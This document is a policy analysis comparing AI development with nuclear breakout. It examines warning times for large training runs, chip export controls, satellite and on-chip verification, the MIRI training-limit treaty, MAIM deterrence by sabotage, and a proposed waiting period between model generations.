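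The model assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. OpenAI's capacity grew at that pace in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI finds that the total power of chips sold each quarter takes nine months to double. If the follower's capacity grew more slowly, its catch-up time would shrink more slowly too. Gan presents the inputs as illustrations, not estimates of any country's position, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the number of months.

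Catching up with the leader gives the follower a dangerous capability only if the leader stopped at a dangerous level. If the leader stopped well short of that, the follower would have further to go with nobody left to copy. In Gan's example, the follower would then advance at only about 13% of the speed the leader could manage from the same point, so reaching a dangerous capability could take several times as long as catching up.

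## Whether slowing and monitoring AI development would give warning

Governments could stop a dash for a dangerous AI capability only if the dash took longer than they needed to detect it, confirm it, decide what to do and act. The same is true of a nuclear breakout. But no international agency is responsible for detecting an AI dash, and its last stage might take weeks or even hours. The main proposals for gaining time resemble the measures other governments tried on Iran: export controls, inspections, agreed limits and the threat of attack.

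### The budget for one training run

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes a training run of 10²⁷ operations, roughly the largest reported so far. How long the run takes depends on the data centre's computing capacity. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that Horinger has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Both figures are lower than those in the earlier table of training times. If training again uses 40% of capacity, the run would take about 26 days at Colossus 2 and about a year at Horinger.

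The table sets these two run times against illustrative figures for the first three stages of the budget.

| | Inspectors at the site | Satellites and intelligence only |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 day | 60 days |
| Confirm | 2 days | 14 days |
| Decide | 14 days | 14 days |
| Usable warning in a 26-day run | 9 days | none |
| Usable warning in a one-year run | 11 months | 9 months |

With inspectors at the site, nine days of the shorter run would remain. In the nuclear example, an emergency air strike took two days and one at a normal pace took 21, so only the emergency strike would come in time. Without inspectors, the developer would finish the model before anyone noticed. The one-year run leaves time for either kind of strike, but not for sanctions.

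A government dealing with a company on its own territory is much better placed. If it had the legal power, it could order the company to stop and cut off its electricity within a day.

There would be far less time to respond if a developer could reach the threshold by post-training a model it already has. If that took a hundredth of the compute, Colossus 2 would need about six hours. Inspectors could hardly confirm a violation in that time, let alone get a government to decide what to do. The only useful warning would come from testing the existing model beforehand and finding that it was already close to the threshold.

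### What outsiders can see

The nuclear comparison works best for large data centres, because they are easy to spot and use enormous amounts of power. Cottier and Bye made their estimate from commercial satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs at Horinger, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and concluded that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans suggested that the buildings were running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

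Private researchers could therefore find one of China's largest AI sites and estimate its size without anyone's permission. Their estimate still covers a wide range. The same 10²⁷ run would take about seven months at the top of the range and more than two years at the bottom. A satellite can show that a building is busy, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

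Inspectors would need evidence from the chips themselves to learn what the chips are doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early design for collecting that evidence. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in their memory for inspectors to retrieve later. Developers would keep enough records of each training run to prove how they had produced those weights. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could amass a large uncounted stock. The design does not involve consumer devices and is meant to keep developers' data and models confidential.

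The parts of Shavit's proposal have close nuclear counterparts. The saved weights serve the same purpose as a camera or a swipe sample, the training records resemble a plant's accounts, and tracking chips is like monitoring the workshops that made Iran's centrifuges. But Shavit described narrower technical problems for others to solve, not a system inspectors could install.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. No comparable method can detect a harmful AI ability before it causes harm, and attempts to read a model's workings from its weights have not produced evidence that all experts would accept. Shavit's approach avoids part of this problem because chips and training runs are physical and can be counted. However, inspectors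 would be verifying a limit on computation, which is only loosely related to danger.

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that verifying nuclear and AI agreements poses broadly similar problems. Both involve private companies as well as governments, sensitive information, well-funded adversaries and national inventories of goods with civilian uses. The main difference was political. States treated AI as a fairly low security priority, so they would probably accept less costly and intrusive checks than they had for nuclear weapons. Baker expected that difference to shrink if the risks became more pressing.

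By late 2026 governments were taking the risks more seriously, but they had not created an inspectorate. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no equivalent of the IAEA's independent inspectors, or of the IAEA board's duty to report violations to the Security Council.

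Three days earlier, China and the United States had announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House text calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The channel could save days at the confirmation stage, because one government could ask the other about something it had seen. It would not help either government detect a secret dash, and a government making one would have no reason to answer truthfully.

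### Chip controls as a delay

Export controls on AI chips, like controls on centrifuge parts, reduce the number of machines available. The chip controls start from a stronger position because few companies design leading AI chips, whereas by Kemp's account almost any state could build a basic centrifuge.

The Council on Foreign Relations measured the value of the controls in time. It calculated that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 is roughly as fast as an H100 in training, so the shipment would provide as much computing power as about 37 sites like Horinger.

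Other estimates suggest that China will remain short of chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips need. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

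The shortage of chips delays a follower less than these ratios suggest. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, a 14-fold gap disappears in 2.4 years. A site like Horinger could then match what Colossus 2 can do today, in the same time and with no new chips. If the cut were tenfold a year, closing the gap would take 14 months. Colossus 2 would benefit from the same methods, so controls can preserve a lead for much longer than they can keep a follower below a fixed danger level.

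The actual lead was shorter still. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. This suggests that Chinese developers make up for much of their hardware shortage by learning from the leaders. It does not prove that controls achieve little, because China might have been level without them.

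China's total stock of chips also matters more than its largest site. By the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, according to Cottier and Bye, who rate each at 0.76 of an H100. If a government could use them all for one run, they would complete 10²⁷ operations in about six weeks. Linking so many chips would be very difficult, and most are already in use for other work. Even so, a government planning for the worst should not count on having the year that Horinger alone would need.

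Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip controls while also working with China on AI safety. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would strengthen the controls. The two aims are compatible but in tension. The United States withheld enrichment technology from Iran throughout their talks, but it could offer relief from other sanctions in return. China, however, might want chips more than any other concession.

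### A treaty to limit training

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have the most detailed proposal for an agreed limit. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them.

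The ban sets a very low limit, a thousandth of the largest reported training run. The run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was already about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous ability, and they thought a limit that was too high would do far more harm than one that was too low.

Sixteen H100s would take about five years to complete 10²⁴ operations, so a group below the chip limit could make little progress at first. The next table shows how long the same chips would need to match a model trained today with 10²⁴ operations, if methods kept improving.

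| Years of further research | Compute needed falls 3 times a year | Compute needed falls 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 20 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 18 days |
| 3 | 2 months | 2 days |

This is why the draft also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues assume the slower rate and warn that ordinary consumer computers would still eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be both impossible and wrong. They also fear sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold saving, equal to about two years of normal progress.

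A research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because research doesn't give off heat that satellites can detect, as chips do. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Iran had far fewer nuclear scientists, yet outside estimates of how much weapons work they had done still differed by years.

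Inspectors would also need a far more complete count of chips than of Iran's 60% uranium, for which counting about nine-tenths would be enough. If they missed 1% of the Ascend 910Cs sold by March 2026, those chips could together complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about four days, but would need more than 11 years for a run of 10²⁷. A stricter limit on the size of runs therefore keeps the world further from danger but requires a much more complete count.

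That inventory keeps growing. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips made after today would provide about 70% of the total within a year, so tracking only new production would cover most capacity. Scher and colleagues argue against relying on this, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and even a small share of a very large stock is a lot of chips.

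The MIRI draft's weakest point is how much it would leave in place. The 2015 deal took most of Iran's enriched uranium and centrifuges out of use, but the MIRI draft would let people go on using existing models and keep the chips running under inspection. A government that expelled the inspectors could start a large training run the same day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that this makes "breakout time too short". If governments instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild.

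They accept the shorter time because people would lose less under the agreement, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce it would be enough. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and no government found a workable response, which is a reason to doubt that optimism. Governments would find it even harder to respond if the United States or China violated the AI treaty.

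The time assumptions also explain why the draft is meant to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by just the United States and China would last only until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years, and they want a halt that could last decades. They accept that the political will for such a halt does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

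Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubted that an agreed halt could work. They argued that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification the treaty would be "toothless". They proposed that states rely instead on the threat of sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin with covert sabotage, then launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Each state would hold back because it would expect this response.

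The assumption about time is that rivals can detect a dangerous project and act against it before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not easily avoid this by building underground. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times longer and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere during the extra years. Iran put centrifuges under mountains, but a centrifuge hall needs far less power and cooling than the largest data centres.

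They compare covert sabotage with Stuxnet, which took years to prepare and probably delayed Iran by only a few months. A saboteur targeting a 26-day training run would need to have everything ready before it began. But a short delay could matter more in AI. If automated research made progress ten times faster, as Hendrycks and colleagues suppose in one example, stopping a project for three months would prevent as much progress as now takes two and a half years. Other governments would still gain only three months to take other measures.

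Barnett and Scher say such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and has enough ability to sabotage them. Otherwise, a state may fail to stop a real dash, or may attack a project that posed no threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race but warns that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other covert interference, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

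Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They want states to communicate in advance which steps would follow which provocations, build data centres away from cities, allow some transparency into them and agree not to fortify them. Their plan therefore includes much of what a treaty would contain. Under the MIRI draft, members would disrupt a violator's project if nothing else worked. The two proposals differ on whether states should sign a limit first, but both require monitoring data centres and being willing to attack them.

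The published plan does not define what would count as going too far. A state can treat 60% enriched uranium as a provocation because its purpose is well known. Hendrycks and colleagues describe setting such thresholds for AI as a "wicked" problem, one with no clear point at which it is solved. In 2025 they also called MAIM the default situation, yet companies trained much larger models in 2026. Perhaps rivals did not regard those models as bids for dominance, in which case the threat has not yet been tested on the kind of project it is meant to deter.

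### A wait between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for slower gains in AI capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The November essay instead suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that period, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The government could also block dangerous training inside a company, which would give it the legal power it lacks to stop a domestic dash. Anthropic said it would voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

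*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both estimated the resulting delays with a model the AI Futures Project built. The table combines their median results.

| Length of wait | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
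| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the last model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", but the estimated delays are much shorter. Both sets of figures depend on the same uncertain model, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day version to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

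These criticisms are about the wait as a delay, but it might be more useful as a warning. Testers would have 60 to 90 days to examine a finished model before it could speed up work on its successor. The IAEA's 180-day notice of a new nuclear plant serves a similar purpose. The benefit depends on whether testers can find a dangerous ability during the wait and whether anyone acts on what they find.

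Whether a delay gives warning also depends on knowing when it began. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a short digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until the delay ends. The delay would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The fingerprint fixes the start date and identifies the model. To confirm that nobody used the model early, an auditor would need access to the company's internal work, which is one reason Amodei also wants evaluators placed inside the companies. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators.

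Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks a slowdown at home cannot make the risk very small, because that would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter. If the lead is six months, a 126-day delay would use up about two-thirds of it, although Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down somewhat. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei regards a pause as the greater danger. They disagree partly about China and partly about how long it takes to learn to build such systems safely, and neither question can be settled by calculations about chips.

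### Where AI differs most from uranium

A developer can quickly copy a finished model, so an attack on the data centre may destroy the chips but leave the model intact elsewhere. The time in which other governments can act on a warning therefore ends more abruptly than in a nuclear breakout, where they might still have months while the state builds the device.

One reply is that copies need chips to run, so controls on chips would still limit how many copies a state could run and how much research or military work they could do. This is a good reply for automated research, which might need thousands of copies working at once, but a much weaker one for biological weapons, where a single copy in the wrong hands might be enough. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must act before anyone trains such a model, because afterwards they would have to monitor how people used AI as well as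 how companies trained it.

If AI speeds up its own development, governments will also have less time at every step. At the tenfold pace in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, steps that once took a year would take about five weeks. Governments would still need two weeks to decide, or 15 months if they moved as slowly as the IAEA's board did over Iran. The waiting period addresses this danger more directly than chip controls do, but it would slow only the developers that obeyed it.

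Civilian use makes every stage harder. Power reactors also need enriched uranium, but only a small number of plants make it, and few businesses would notice if one closed for an inspection. AI chips serve customers in almost every industry, so a false alarm that shut a large data centre would be expensive. That gives governments a reason to wait for better evidence, and in a 26-day run each day of waiting would use up one of the nine days.

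Shavit proposes monitoring only large concentrations of specialised chips. This would work well as long as dangerous training needed such concentrations. But to be safe, the threshold might have to be as low as MIRI's limit of 16 chips. Inspectors would then have to visit universities and small companies as well as the few giant sites that make the nuclear comparison attractive.
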